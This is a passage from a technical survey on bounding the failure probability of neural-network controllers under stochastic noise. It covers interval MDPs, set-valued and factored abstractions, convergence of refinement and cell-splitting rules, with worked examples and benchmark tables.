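As with noise-free motion, linear bounds on the network give a tighter range for the mean than separate boxes for the state and the command. If the state x lies in [0, 1], the network's command is u = −0.5x, and the mean is x + u, then the boxes give [−0.5, 1] and the linear bounds give the exact range, [0, 0.5].

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the system fails above 1, the separate boxes give an upper bound of 0.5 on the probability of failure in one step, while the linear bounds give 0.159.

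Suppose a linear system has mean Ax + Bu, and the linear functions Lⱼ(x) and Uⱼ(x) bound the network's j-th output uⱼ from below and above on the cell. Replacing uⱼ with Uⱼ(x) where Bᵢⱼ is positive and with Lⱼ(x) where it is negative gives an upper bound on the i-th coordinate of the mean. This bound is a single linear function of x, so its maximum over a box is at a corner determined by the signs of its coefficients. Non-linear dynamics also require linear bounds on f.

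Alternatively, one can add a final layer that computes Ax + Bπ(x), as in the taxiing benchmark, and use a verifier to bound the mean directly.

Dutreix and Coogan bound the mean of the next state, F(x), using mixed monotonicity, a property of many traffic and biological models. F is mixed monotone if it has a decomposition function g(x, y) that never falls when x rises, never rises when y rises, and equals F(x) when y = x. On a cell from a to b, F then lies between g(a, b) and g(b, a), so two evaluations of g are enough to bound it.

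The tightness of these bounds depends on the choice of g. For the controller above, F(x) = 0.5x. One valid choice is g(x, y) = x − 0.5y, where the second term represents the network's correction. It gives [−0.5, 1], the same interval as the separate boxes. The choice g(x, y) = 0.5x gives the tighter interval [0, 0.5]. Finding a good decomposition function for a trained network with no simple formula is a separate problem.

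### A satisfiability query for ReLU controllers

*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles the network and the dynamics in one query. It considers linear systems with Gaussian noise, controlled by a ReLU network that reads sensor measurements. For each pair of cells S and S′, it computes only an upper bound on the transition probability.

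If no state in S leads into S′ with probability at least q, then q is an upper bound on the probability of moving from S to S′. Checking this exactly involves an awkward integral, so Sun and colleagues use a simpler condition. S′ is a polytope, so a state inside it is on the inner side of all its faces. The probability of landing in S′ therefore can't exceed the probability of landing on the inner side of any one face.

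The augmented set of S′ contains every mean of the next state for which the next state lies on the inner side of each face of S′, taken separately, with probability at least q. For Gaussian noise, this set is S′ with its faces shifted outwards if q is below 1/2 and inwards if q is above 1/2. If the mean is outside the augmented set, the next state lies in S′ with probability less than q.

The solver then searches for a state in S, an on or off setting for every ReLU, a network output consistent with both, and a resulting mean inside the augmented set. This is a satisfiability modulo convex optimisation problem, in which a logic solver proposes the on and off settings and a convex optimiser checks whether any state, output and mean fit them. Because the state and the output appear in the same query, the solver can't pair a state with an output that the network would never give there.

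Raising q shrinks the augmented set, so binary search can find the point where solutions disappear. In the example with means in [0.4, 0.8], σ = 0.5 and target [1, 2], the query has a solution up to q = 0.345. Starting from the range 0 to 1, the search narrows this threshold to between 0.344 and 0.352 in seven queries. The algorithm has to return the upper end, 0.352, because the solver has ruled out every state at that value.

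The true maximum is 0.336, so little precision is lost here. The loss is larger for the target [0, 1], where the query has a solution up to 0.841 but the true maximum is 0.683. With a mean of 0.5, the next state is below 1 with probability 0.841 and above 0 with the same probability, but the query does not account for the state missing the target on both sides. The loss is smaller for targets that are wide compared with the noise.

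In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the network receives the robot's position only indirectly, as distances measured by a LiDAR scanner, which sends out laser beams in fixed directions. As long as a beam hits the same wall from everywhere in a cell, the measured distance is a linear function of position and can be included in the query. They take their cells from earlier work on verifying neural controllers for robots with such sensors.

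### From transition bounds to failure bounds

The simplest recursion multiplies each upper transition bound by the failure bound of its target and adds up the products:

P̂ₖ₊₁(S) = Σ P̂(S, S′) · P̂ₖ(S′).

This is sound, but the upper bounds can add up to more than 1. Sun and colleagues therefore stop adding them once the total reaches 1, which is equivalent to the adversary's step in robust value iteration with every lower bound set to 0.

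For the left cell in the two-cell grid, the plain sum gives a two-step bound of 0.379. Stopping once the probabilities total 1 lowers it to 0.364, and also using the lower probabilities gives 0.363. In this case, leaving out the lower probabilities barely changes the two-step bound and halves the number of probability bounds to compute.

Sun and colleagues define their safety probability as the probability of being in an unsafe state after exactly k steps, so a robot that passes through an obstacle and comes out before step k doesn't count as unsafe. Bounding the probability of failing at any time within k steps requires making unsafe cells absorbing by resetting their value to 1 in every round.

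Their other improvement concerns target cells that are far apart. Suppose the means from a large cell cover [0, 4] and σ = 0.5. The cells [0, 1] and [3, 4] can each be reached with probability up to 0.683, but from different starting points. No single starting point makes both likely, yet the separate bounds let the adversary split all the probability between them.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues pick a small threshold p and test whether the augmented sets of the two targets overlap at q = p. If the sets don't overlap, no mean gives both targets a probability of p or more, so the researchers merge the targets into one node. Its transition bound is the larger of the two original bounds plus p (or 2p, if that is higher). With p = 0.05, the merged bound in the example is 0.733, while the separate bounds add up to 1.366. With p = 0.01, the augmented sets overlap, so the targets can't be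 merged.

The merged node takes the higher failure bound of its two members. This can outweigh the benefit of merging, so the algorithm merges only if the new product is smaller than the sum of the two old ones. The test doesn't account for the rule of stopping at a total of 1, so merging occasionally makes the result worse. For example, if the two targets have failure bounds of 0.3 and 0.03 and all other targets have a bound of 0, the merge passes the test because 0.220 is less than 0.225, but stopping at 1 without merging gives 0.214.

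### The robot-navigation test

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot that drives to a goal in a two-dimensional workspace with obstacles. Each step adds the network's output and Gaussian noise to the robot's position. The network has three hidden layers with 32 units in total, making it much smaller than the collision-avoidance networks in the verification contest.

They compared their bounds with those from the interval-chain method of Lahijanian and colleagues on the same coarse partition, and theirs were tighter at all three horizons tested (3, 6 and 9 steps). They show the comparison as maps of the workspace and don't quantify the improvement. The adversary in an interval model already can't assign a total probability above 1, so the improvement must come from the merging or from the way each method computed its transition bounds, but it isn't clear which.

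For one cell, they also simulated about 10,000 trajectories. All the computed bounds were above the observed frequency of unsafe outcomes, and merging combined with splitting a nearby cell gave the tightest bounds. The gap between bound and frequency grew with the horizon. This agreement is a useful check on the program, but a test on one small network in two dimensions is weak evidence of how the method would perform on larger systems.

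### Work since 2021

A brief search for papers from 2023 to 2026 found no follow-up that uses an interval model to bound the failure probability of a fixed neural controller under continuous noise, though a longer search might. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) verifies trained policies, but it does so by constructing the discrete-time Markov chain that a policy induces. The paper classes Bacci and Parker's models as finite-branching, so those models don't cover continuous noise either.

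Most recent work on interval models for continuous noise is about designing controllers. Examples are *IMPaCT* (2024), which presents a tool of that name, and *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, by Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti. The older *Efficiency through Uncertainty* also computes strategies, for systems with linear dynamics. Verifying a fixed controller should be easier with these methods, because each cell then has only one action. Gracia and Lahijanian's method, for instance, allows non-linear dynamics and requires only a way to enclose the next states. If f includes the network, a neural network verifier can help compute that enclosure.

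Some of the effort has gone into avoiding the finite model altogether. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, identifies scalability as the main difficulty of finite abstractions and describes certificates as an alternative. A certificate is a function on the continuous state space whose existence proves the property. To bound the failure probability, one can look for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average from any safe state. The same induction as for the IMDP then shows that

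Fail(k, x) ≤ B(x) + c·k.

In the approach Abate describes, B is a second neural network trained on samples of the system's behaviour. A solver then checks whether it meets the conditions over the whole state space. This requires no grid, but failure to find a certificate proves nothing about the controller. Gracia and Lahijanian also describe certificate methods as more conservative than abstractions.

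## Where precision is lost, and models tighter than intervals

A cell's bound must hold for every start in the cell, so the method loses precision when the bound exceeds the highest true failure probability among those starts. In the running example, the two-step bound of 0.125 for cell B equals that maximum, so it is exact, even though a start at 1.5 fails with probability only 0.059. Most bounds are not exact, because every stage of the method can add excess, from bounding the network to repeating the step over a long horizon.

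### Losses in building the model

If loose network bounds let the adversary shift a probability δ from one next cell to another, the failure bound rises by δ times the difference between the two cells' values. The increase is therefore zero where both actions lead to equally dangerous cells, and largest where one action leads to failure and the other to safety. Loose bounds at later steps also raise the failure bound. Bounding each logit separately raised the two-step bound for B from 0.125 to 0.348, with 0.058 of the increase coming from the loose bounds in B and 0.165 from those in C, one step later.

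The error from enclosing the successors can compound. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting cell is a square centred there. The smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and in an unfolding the next step starts from that whole box. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set of states, although the system never moves two states further apart. Octagons are exact in this example, because bounds on x + y and x − y describe the rotated square.

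On a fixed grid, the enclosure starts from a grid cell at every step, so its width can't compound this way. It may still touch cells that no true successor enters, and the adversary can then assign probability to them.

Merging cells and counting partly unsafe cells as failed also raise the bound, as earlier examples showed.

Even if every enclosure and every probability interval is exact, the IMDP itself loses precision in two ways.

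### Probabilities that move together

Take the cell from the previous section whose next state has a mean between 0.4 and 0.8 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. Suppose that landing below 0 or above 2 is a failure, that landing in [1, 2] leads to failure later with probability 0.5, and that [0, 1] is safe. The failure probability of a state is then

P(below 0) + P(above 2) + 0.5 · P(in [1, 2]).

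This is 0.270 for a state with mean 0.4. It falls to about 0.22 as the mean increases and rises again to 0.231 at 0.8, so the true worst case is 0.270. The IMDP gives 0.310:

| Next state | Later failure probability | True probability at mean 0.4 | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| In [0, 1] | 0 | 0.673 | 0.601 |
| In [1, 2] | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.179 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
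| Failure probability | | 0.270 | 0.310 |

No state in the cell has the adversary's distribution. Its probability of landing below 0 comes from a mean of 0.4, while its probabilities of landing in [0, 1] and above 2 come from a mean of 0.8. In the real system, moving the mean to the right raises the risk of landing above 2 and lowers the risk of landing below 0. The intervals don't capture this connection because they bound each probability separately.

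The simple recursion that Sun and colleagues start from adds up the upper bounds, which gives 0.388. Their rule of stopping once the total reaches 1 wouldn't help here, because the upper probabilities of the three dangerous outcomes add up to only 0.556. The IMDP gives a tighter bound because it assigns the safe cell a probability of at least 0.601.

If landing below 0 is also safe, the two remaining dangerous outcomes are both on the right. Their probabilities are highest at the same mean, 0.8, so the true worst case and the IMDP bound are both 0.176. More generally, the intervals lose no precision in a step if a single state in the cell maximizes the probability of every dangerous next cell.

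This loss can occur with a controller that keeps a pole upright or a car in its lane, because there are unsafe states on both sides. Smaller cells reduce the loss because the mean varies less within each one. Splitting the example cell at a mean of 0.6 lowers the bound to the true value of 0.270.

### The position within the cell

The second loss occurs even when there are no probabilities to mix up. Let x lie in [0, 1], and let the system fail with probability 0.4x at each step and otherwise move to 1 − x. Its two-step failure probability is

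0.4x + (1 − 0.4x) · 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 − 0.16x(1 − x),

which is highest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it equals 0.40.

With the whole interval as one cell, the one-step failure probability lies in [0, 0.4], and this range is exact. But the adversary can choose 0.4 at both steps, which gives a two-step failure probability of 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64. The real system can't do this, because it fails with probability 0.4 only at 1, and if it survives that step it moves to 0, where it can't fail in the next step. The IMDP allows it because it stores only the fact that the system is still in the cell.

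With two equal cells the bound is 0.52, because the adversary must now alternate between the halves. Four cells give 0.46. For n equal cells the bound is 0.4 + 0.24/n, so it takes 24 cells to come within 0.01 of the true value.

To lower the bound, the model has to distinguish more states. A more precise description of the transition probabilities would not help. The state could be at 1, so any sound model with a single cell must allow a failure probability of 0.4 at every step.

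The running example doesn't have this problem, because the worst start in each cell leads to the worst point of the next. Many good controllers behave more like the system that moves from x to 1 − x. They move the system from dangerous positions to safer ones, so a risky step is usually followed by a less risky one. An IMDP with large cells misses much of this benefit.

### Accumulation over the horizon

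Each update of robust value iteration takes a weighted average of the next cells' values. If those values are at most e too high, their average is also at most e too high, and the update adds its own one-step error. Gracia and Lahijanian use this argument in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* to show that the total error after k steps is at most the sum of the k one-step errors. The updates therefore don't amplify errors, although a one-step error can be large, for instance when boxes keep growing in an unfolding.

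A small loss of precision at each step can add up to a large one over many steps. If the failure probability in the last example is 0.004x instead of 0.4x and the system runs for 100 steps from x = 1, only every second step carries risk, so the true probability of failure over the run is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or 0.182. With a single cell, the adversary applies the highest risk at all 100 steps, and the bound is 0.330. The average loss is only about 0.0015 per step, but the final bound is almost twice the true value. With four cells, the bound falls to 0.222.

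### How to measure the gap

For a trained network, the true failure probability is unknown, so one can't subtract it from the bound to find the error. A lower bound on the failure probability, computed with the second calculation described earlier, shows how large the error can be. In the system that fails with probability 0.4x, a four-cell model puts the two-step failure probability for starts in [0, 0.25] between 0.30 and 0.46. The true values range from 0.37 to 0.40, so 0.03 of the 0.16 gap is a real difference between starting states, and the other 0.13 comes from the model.

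Simulation can show how much room there is to tighten an upper bound on failure probability. If runs from one start in a cell establish with 95% confidence that the failure probability there is at least 0.25, then with the same confidence no sound upper bound for that cell can be below 0.25. But a low simulated frequency doesn't prove that the bound is loose, because the runs may have missed the worst start in the cell.

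In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian compared computed bounds with simulations on three benchmarks, running 1,000 simulations from each of 100 randomly chosen cells. The average success frequency always lay between the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, and always closer to the upper bound. Most of the imprecision was therefore in the lower bound, which in verification means the probability of failure is overestimated.

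The user can find which stage to improve by replacing one component at a time and solving the model again, since neither a lower bound nor a simulation identifies that stage. If octagons give a much lower bound than boxes on the same controller, the box enclosures were causing the loss of precision. If exact network bounds change almost nothing, a better network verifier would help little.

### Transition sets richer than intervals

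Intervals do not record how probabilities vary together, so one can try to replace them. Gracia and Lahijanian do this for systems with general noise, using the noise pieces and enclosures described in the previous section.

In their introductory example, the noise has five equally likely pieces. From one starting cell, the first piece can lead to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which can lead to cell 5 or 6. No piece is certain to land in a particular cell, so every lower probability is 0. The upper probability is 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, each of which only one piece can reach, and 2/5 for the other four.

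Suppose failure is certain from cells 1, 2 and 3 and impossible from the rest. The adversary can assign probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 to the three dangerous cells, so the IMDP's upper bound on the failure probability is 1. But the fourth and fifth noise pieces always lead to safe cells, so the true probability can't exceed 0.6.

Three richer models exclude some or all of these impossible distributions:

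- A two-layer IMDP also has intervals for groups of cells that don't overlap, here {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The fifth noise piece always lands in {5, 6}, so that group gets at least 1/5, and the bound falls to 0.8.
- A multi-interval MDP allows groups that overlap, such as {4, 5} and {5, 6}. Each of these two must get at least 1/5, but the adversary can satisfy both requirements by putting the same 1/5 in cell 5. The bound is still 0.8.
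- A set-valued MDP gives each noise piece its exact probability and lets the adversary choose only where that piece lands among the cells it can reach. The bound is 0.6.

The set-valued model comes from a 2007 paper on planning by Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros. In their version, the adversary picks a single cell for each noise piece. Gracia and Lahijanian let it divide a piece's probability among several cells. Soundness requires this because, from a given state, part of a piece may lead to one cell and the rest to another.

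The extra freedom doesn't complicate the calculation, because the adversary never gains by dividing a piece. The highest value comes from sending all of it to the worst cell it can reach. One update is

Vₖ(s) = Σ P(c) · max Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the noise pieces c, and the maximum is over the cells s′ that piece c can reach from s. The program doesn't even have to sort the cells. A multi-interval MDP, by contrast, requires a linear program for every state and action in every update.

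Gracia and Lahijanian prove that set-valued MDPs are at least as tight as multi-interval MDPs with the same cells and noise pieces, for any choice of groups. For each noise piece and group, if all the next states in the piece's enclosure lie in the group, the set-valued model assigns all of the piece's probability to the group, as the lower bound requires. If the enclosure doesn't touch the group, the model assigns none of that probability to it, as the upper bound requires. Every distribution that the set-valued model allows therefore satisfies all the intervals. Ordinary IMDPs are multi-interval MDPs whose groups are single cells, so the result covers them too.

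In the experiments, the average gap between a cell's bounds on the probability of success shrank in every case. The times in the table are for solving the model.

| Benchmark | Cells | Noise pieces | Gap, IMDP | Gap, set-valued | Time, IMDP | Time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.6 min | 0.7 min |
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
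| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 | 4.7 min | 10.6 min |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
| Temperature, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

A set-valued model can also reach a given precision with fewer cells. On the two-variable unicycle, the set-valued model had a gap of 0.033 with 2,026 cells, smaller than the IMDP's gap with 5,626 cells. Building and solving the set-valued model took 1.8 minutes, compared with 19.3 minutes for that IMDP.

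The temperature benchmark comes closest to verifying a trained policy because its controller is fixed, although the controller is a look-up table rather than a network. With four rooms and a horizon of 15 steps, the average upper bound on the failure probability fell from 0.143 to 0.025. The simulated success rate was 1.000 to three decimal places, so even the bound of 0.025 was mostly overestimation.

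Memory use and running time depend on the number of variables. A set-valued MDP stores one probability per noise piece and, for each starting cell, a list of the cells that each piece can reach. With two variables, this took less memory than the IMDP's intervals. With four rooms, it took 0.54 GB, compared with 0.20 GB for the IMDP, because the enclosures touch more cells and overlap more. Multi-interval MDPs were much slower, and on the three-variable unicycle they exceeded the six-hour limit with 65 or more noise pieces. All the programs ran in MATLAB on a single processor thread. Optimised solvers already exist for IMDPs but not for the other models, so the timings compare only the basic algorithms.

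Both the theorem and the experiments compare the models with IMDPs built from the same enclosures. For additive Gaussian noise, an IMDP can instead use the exact intervals from the midpoint rule, and the IMDP can then be the tighter model. In the example with danger on both sides, the set-valued model gives 0.388 at best, however thin the noise pieces are, while the IMDP with exact intervals gives 0.310.

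The set-valued model does worse there because the adversary can combine strong noise to the left with a mean of 0.4 and strong noise to the right with a mean of 0.8. The exact intervals limit this because they require a probability of at least 0.601 for the safe cell.

A model that imposed both kinds of constraint at once would be sound because the true distribution satisfies both, but finding the adversary's best choice would again require a linear program. Set-valued models are most useful where no exact intervals are available. Two of the three benchmarks lack exact intervals because the noise acts partly through friction in one and multiplies the state in the other.

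### Does a finer partition always help?

For IMDPs built from enclosures of the next states, the excess may not vanish as the cells shrink. Suppose half of the noise leads from a cell into a dangerous region and half leads to safety. Suppose also that the dynamics stretch the cell, so that the enclosure of the next states for each noise piece is always wider than one cell and touches at least two.

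Each noise piece that leads to danger then adds its full probability to the upper bounds of at least two dangerous cells, so these bounds add up to at least 1 instead of 0.5. All the lower bounds are 0, because no enclosure fits inside a single cell. The adversary can therefore send all the probability to danger or none of it, which bounds the failure probability only between 0 and 1. Smaller cells don't change this, because the dynamics stretch them too. Representing the whole dangerous region by one state only moves the problem to the cells from which the system can reach that region.

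Gracia and Lahijanian turn this argument into a theorem in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*. The theorem is stated for every system that stretches some region, but the proof constructs a particular system. The proof therefore shows that refinement can fail to converge for such IMDPs, but not that it fails for every system that stretches.

Gracia and Lahijanian also give a condition that guarantees convergence. It uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. The ambiguity diameter of a model is the largest such distance between any two distributions that the adversary may choose in the same state. If this diameter goes to 0 as the cells and noise pieces shrink, the upper and lower bounds both converge to the true probability for every finite horizon and every property in LTL on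 finite runs. When a strategy is being designed, it also converges to the best possible one. They leave open whether the condition is necessary.

In the IMDP with bounds of 0 and 1, the adversary can put all of the probability in the dangerous region or all of it in the safe one. Smaller cells don't bring these two distributions closer together, so the ambiguity doesn't vanish. In a set-valued MDP, the adversary can only move each noise piece around within the cells that its enclosure touches. If η is half the diameter of the largest cell, and no noise piece is wider than 2η, the ambiguity diameter is at most

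(4L + 2)η.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how far apart two next states can be relative to the distance between the states and noise values that produced them. The bound goes to 0 as η does, so set-valued models converge. A single state can represent the whole unsafe region, because subdividing it would not change the results.

The theorem guarantees only that refinement reaches any desired precision after finitely many rounds, so convergence may still be too slow to be useful. Suppose L is 10 and the state space is a cube with sides of length 1. Making (4L + 2)η smaller than 0.1 takes about 88,000 square cells with two variables and about 30 billion cells with four.

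The assumptions require bounded noise, which excludes untruncated Gaussian noise, and a Lipschitz closed loop. A ReLU network that outputs a force gives a Lipschitz closed loop if the dynamics are Lipschitz, though the Lipschitz constant L may be very large. A network that picks the highest-scoring action doesn't, because the action jumps at the boundary between two decision regions.

Two case studies agree with the theory. In a temperature-control problem with one variable and a horizon of 20 steps, eight rounds of refinement reduced the set-valued model's largest gap to within 2% but did not improve the IMDP's gap. In a second problem, a cart had to reach a charging station within 60 steps while avoiding obstacles. If it drove through water, it had to dry off on a carpet before going to the station. Over a large part of the state space, the IMDP's lower and upper bounds were practically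 0 and 1 on both the coarse and the fine partition.

Refinement can still narrow the gap of an IMDP of this kind, up to a point. On the two-variable unicycle, the gap fell from 0.156 with 901 cells to 0.064 with 2,026, stayed there with 3,601, and fell to 0.048 with 5,626.

Exact intervals avoid the problem. Gracia and Lahijanian note that IMDPs with the tightest possible intervals, which earlier work computed for additive Gaussian noise or linear dynamics, converge. As a cell shrinks, the means of its next states move closer together, so the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching each target also approach each other, regardless of how many targets a single noise value might reach.

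### Factored models

None of these models solves the storage problem. On the earlier four-variable grid, with 50 intervals per variable, unbounded noise can move the system from any cell to any other, so an ordinary IMDP needs 6.25 million probability intervals for each starting cell and action.

A factored IMDP stores probability intervals for each variable separately. For each starting cell and action, it bounds the probability that each of the four variables lands in each of its 50 intervals, which takes 200 probability intervals instead of 6.25 million. The probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities for its coordinates. The structural IMDPs in the work by Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti mentioned earlier belong to the same line of research.

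Factoring can also make the bound tighter. Suppose each of two variables ends up high with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, independently of the other, and the system fails if exactly one of them is high. If the adversary picks one probability for each variable, the highest failure probability is 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.48. An ordinary IMDP has a separate interval for each of the four combinations:

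| First variable | Second variable | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Failure | [0.12, 0.32] |
| Low | High | Failure | [0.12, 0.32] |
| High | High | Safe | [0.04, 0.16] |
| Low | Low | Safe | [0.36, 0.64] |

The adversary has to leave only 0.04 + 0.36 for the safe combinations, so the bound is 0.60.

Finding the adversary's best product is harder than sorting, because its choices for the variables multiply each other. A simple sound alternative is to let the adversary choose the second variable's probabilities after seeing the first one's outcome, so that the usual sorting step can be applied to one variable at a time. This gives 0.56 in the example. The result is never higher than that of an ordinary IMDP whose intervals are the products of the separate variables' intervals, because every distribution this method allows also satisfies those product intervals.

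Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, construct factored IMDPs from observed transitions and test them on five systems, including a pendulum and a planar robot with four state variables. With the same data and the same overall confidence, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with a method that builds ordinary IMDPs. The factored models also took up to 23 times less memory and were consistently faster to build. Some of the gain in precision is statistical, because the same data support far fewer estimates. The gain could therefore be smaller for a system with known dynamics.

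The construction requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others. Nazeri and colleagues prove that, for a given grid, the product form needs independence at the level of the grid cells. A change of coordinates can sometimes produce this independence. Each variable may depend on the whole previous state, so the construction allows a deterministic neural policy that takes every variable as input. A policy that samples its action is an obstacle if the action affects several variables, because the same random draw then moves them together. The model would then need separate factored probabilities for each action, averaged with weights given by the policy's action probabilities.

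The means can be dependent even when the noise is independent. In the earlier example where the possible means lay on a diagonal line, multiplying the separate maxima gave 0.466 instead of 0.228. A factored model loses the same precision, because the adversary can still combine means for the two variables that never occur together.

Factoring doesn't reduce the number of cells either. Robust value iteration still stores and updates a value for each of the 6.25 million cells at every step. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a compact description of the transitions doesn't automatically give one of the values.

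## Refinement: which cells to split

Refinement tightens the failure bound by splitting cells. Each smaller cell gets its own network bounds and transitions, and its failure bound only has to hold for starting states inside that cell.

In the running example, we can cut B at 1.5 and C at 2.5. Action R then moves each half of B exactly onto the corresponding half of C. The network chooses R with probability at most 0.366 in the right half of B and at most 0.161 in the right half of C, so the two-step bound for starts in [1.5, 2) falls from 0.125 to 0.366 × 0.161, about 0.059. The bound for [1, 1.5) stays at 0.125 because the start x = 1 fails with that probability.

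Neither cut achieves this alone. If only B is cut, its right half still leads to the whole of C, whose one-step bound is 0.25, so the two-step bound for that half of B is 0.092. Cutting only C doesn't change the bound for B, because the adversary can still combine the highest probability of R in B with the more dangerous half of C.

Over four steps, splitting A also tightens the bound, even though the network behaves the same throughout the cell, choosing R with probability 0.5. R moves A onto both halves of B, which now have different bounds, and the adversary always picks the worse half. The four-step bound for [1.5, 2) is 0.117 with A whole. Cutting A at 0.5 lowers it to 0.096, the true value at x = 1.5.

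A splitting rule can therefore use the network's behaviour inside a cell, the failure bounds of the cells it leads to, or both.

### The cost of splitting everywhere

The simplest rule is to split every cell, but a grid with 100 slices per axis already has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10⁸ in four. Halving every cell along each axis multiplies these numbers by 4 and 16, respectively.

Local splitting helps when only the cells along some boundary need to be small, such as the boundary between two actions or the edge of a dangerous region. With 100 slices per axis, a flat boundary crosses about 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in four. Both are about a hundredth of the full grid, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Katz and colleagues give the same worst case for their method and don't expect it to work for controllers that take images as input.

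### Splitting where the network's behaviour varies

For networks that pick a single action in each state, Katz and colleagues begin with one cell covering the whole state space. If a verifier finds several possible actions in a cell, the program splits the cell and examines the parts, down to a minimum cell size. This produces small cells along the decision boundaries and large ones elsewhere.

They compared two ways of splitting. One halves the cell in every dimension, which turns one cell into 16 if there are four inputs. The other uses the corner evaluations described earlier to decide where to cut, and skips any dimension along which neighbouring corners always give the same action. The table gives the time needed to partition the state space of the aircraft model, and of a simplified version in which the intruder's vertical speed is fixed.

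| Splitting rule | Simplified model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of minimum-size cells | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| Halve every dimension | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Choose dimensions by the corners | 5.5 s | 656 s |

The corner rule is faster because it makes fewer cells and fewer verifier calls. But it too scales poorly with dimension, since a cell has 16 corners with four inputs and over a million with 20. For networks with many inputs, Katz and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients to choose which dimension to split.

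A softmax policy gives every action some probability everywhere, so it has no decision boundaries in this sense. Bacci and Parker instead measure the spread of a piece, which is the largest value of π_U(a) − π_L(a) over all actions a. They split the piece until the spread falls below a threshold φ, as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 states in the piece by "hit and run", which repeatedly picks a random direction and jumps to a random point along it, and evaluate the network at each state.
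2. If the sampled probabilities of some action already differ by more than φ, go on to step 3. Otherwise, compute proper bounds with the optimiser and stop if the spread is below φ.
3. Take the action with the widest spread. For each direction in the template, sort the sampled states along that direction and find the best place to cut.
4. Cut along the direction with the best score, leaving each part at least a minimum share of the width.

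Sampling saves time in step 2 because it can prove that a spread is too wide, though not that it is small enough.

The score in step 3 is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the states. States before the cut have label 1, and states after it have label 0. If p is the probability of the action at a state, the loss there is −ln p for label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for label 0. The score is low if the action is likely before the cut and unlikely after it.

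The policy with two hidden units from the section on network bounds shows the benefit. On [−1, 1], its probability of R rises from 0.5 at x = −1 to 0.622 at x = 0, then falls to 0.378 at x = 1, passing 0.5 at x = 0.5. A cut at x = 0.5 scores best and halves the spread from 0.245 to 0.122 in each part. A cut at the midpoint, x = 0, would leave the right part with the full spread.

The rule works less well if the probability never crosses 1/2. In cell B of the running example, the probability of R is at most 0.5, so labelling every state 0 is optimal and the rule puts the cut at the edge of the cell. If each part must have at least a tenth of the width, the larger part still has a spread of 0.22 or 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the whole cell. A cut in the middle would reduce the spread to 0.134.

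Bacci and Parker weight the samples to compensate for skewed probabilities, which can lead to bad cuts. But in the published formula, a weight multiplies a state's contribution to the score under both labels, so it can't move the cut in B. They also report that some cuts produced extremely thin slices, which they attribute to the limited template directions and the curved shape of the policy. The score is probably another cause.

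The threshold φ controls the trade-off between precision and time. With octagons on the cruise-control benchmark, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 raised the number of cells from 2,662 to 7,609 and the running time from 52 to 152 minutes. It also reduced the failure bound by about three quarters.

Some of these splits may be unnecessary, because Bacci and Parker bound each logit separately. In cell B, separate logit bounds give a spread of 0.622 instead of 0.25, so the rule would split the cell even at φ = 0.5. The rule also splits pieces in which every action leads to safety, because it doesn't use the failure bounds.

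### Splitting where the danger varies

MOSAIC, Bacci and Parker's method for faulty actuators, first solves the model, then splits every starting region whose failure bound exceeds a given limit and rebuilds the part of the model that begins there. A smaller starting region gives smaller cells at every later step, so one split can make a whole branch of the model more precise. On their pendulum benchmark, 50 rounds of refinement increased the model from about 160,000 states to 225,000 and revealed new safe regions.

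Suppose the running example has starting region B, a horizon of two steps and a failure probability limit of 0.1. MOSAIC would show that [1.5, 2) meets the limit after one split and that [1.25, 1.5) does after another. However, every start below about 1.158 fails with a probability above 0.1. Upper bounds can't establish this, so MOSAIC would keep splitting that part of the region until the pieces reached the minimum size ε. A sound lower bound above 0.1 would show that further splitting is pointless. Bacci and Parker mention using lower bounds to guide refinement as future work.

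Katz and colleagues also split cells while solving the model, using the current failure bounds. In their model each action has finitely many random outcomes. Write V(c′) for the current bound of cell c′, and V(c, a) for the bound obtained by taking action a from cell c. They compute two quantities for each cell c:

transition range = max over outcomes i of [max V(c′) − min V(c′)], where c′ runs over the cells that outcome i can reach from c,

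action range = max V(c, a) − min V(c, a), where a runs over the actions the network could take in c.

A large transition range means that one outcome can lead to both safe and dangerous cells, depending on where in c the system is. In the running example, with B cut in two, the transition range of A is 0.125 − 0.059 = 0.066. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore split A, which a rule based only on the network's behaviour would never do. The action range shows whether a decision boundary matters, because if climbing and descending are equally dangerous, the network's choice between them makes no difference.

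The table shows what each rule added on the simplified aircraft model.

| Rules in use | Threshold | Cells | Solving time |
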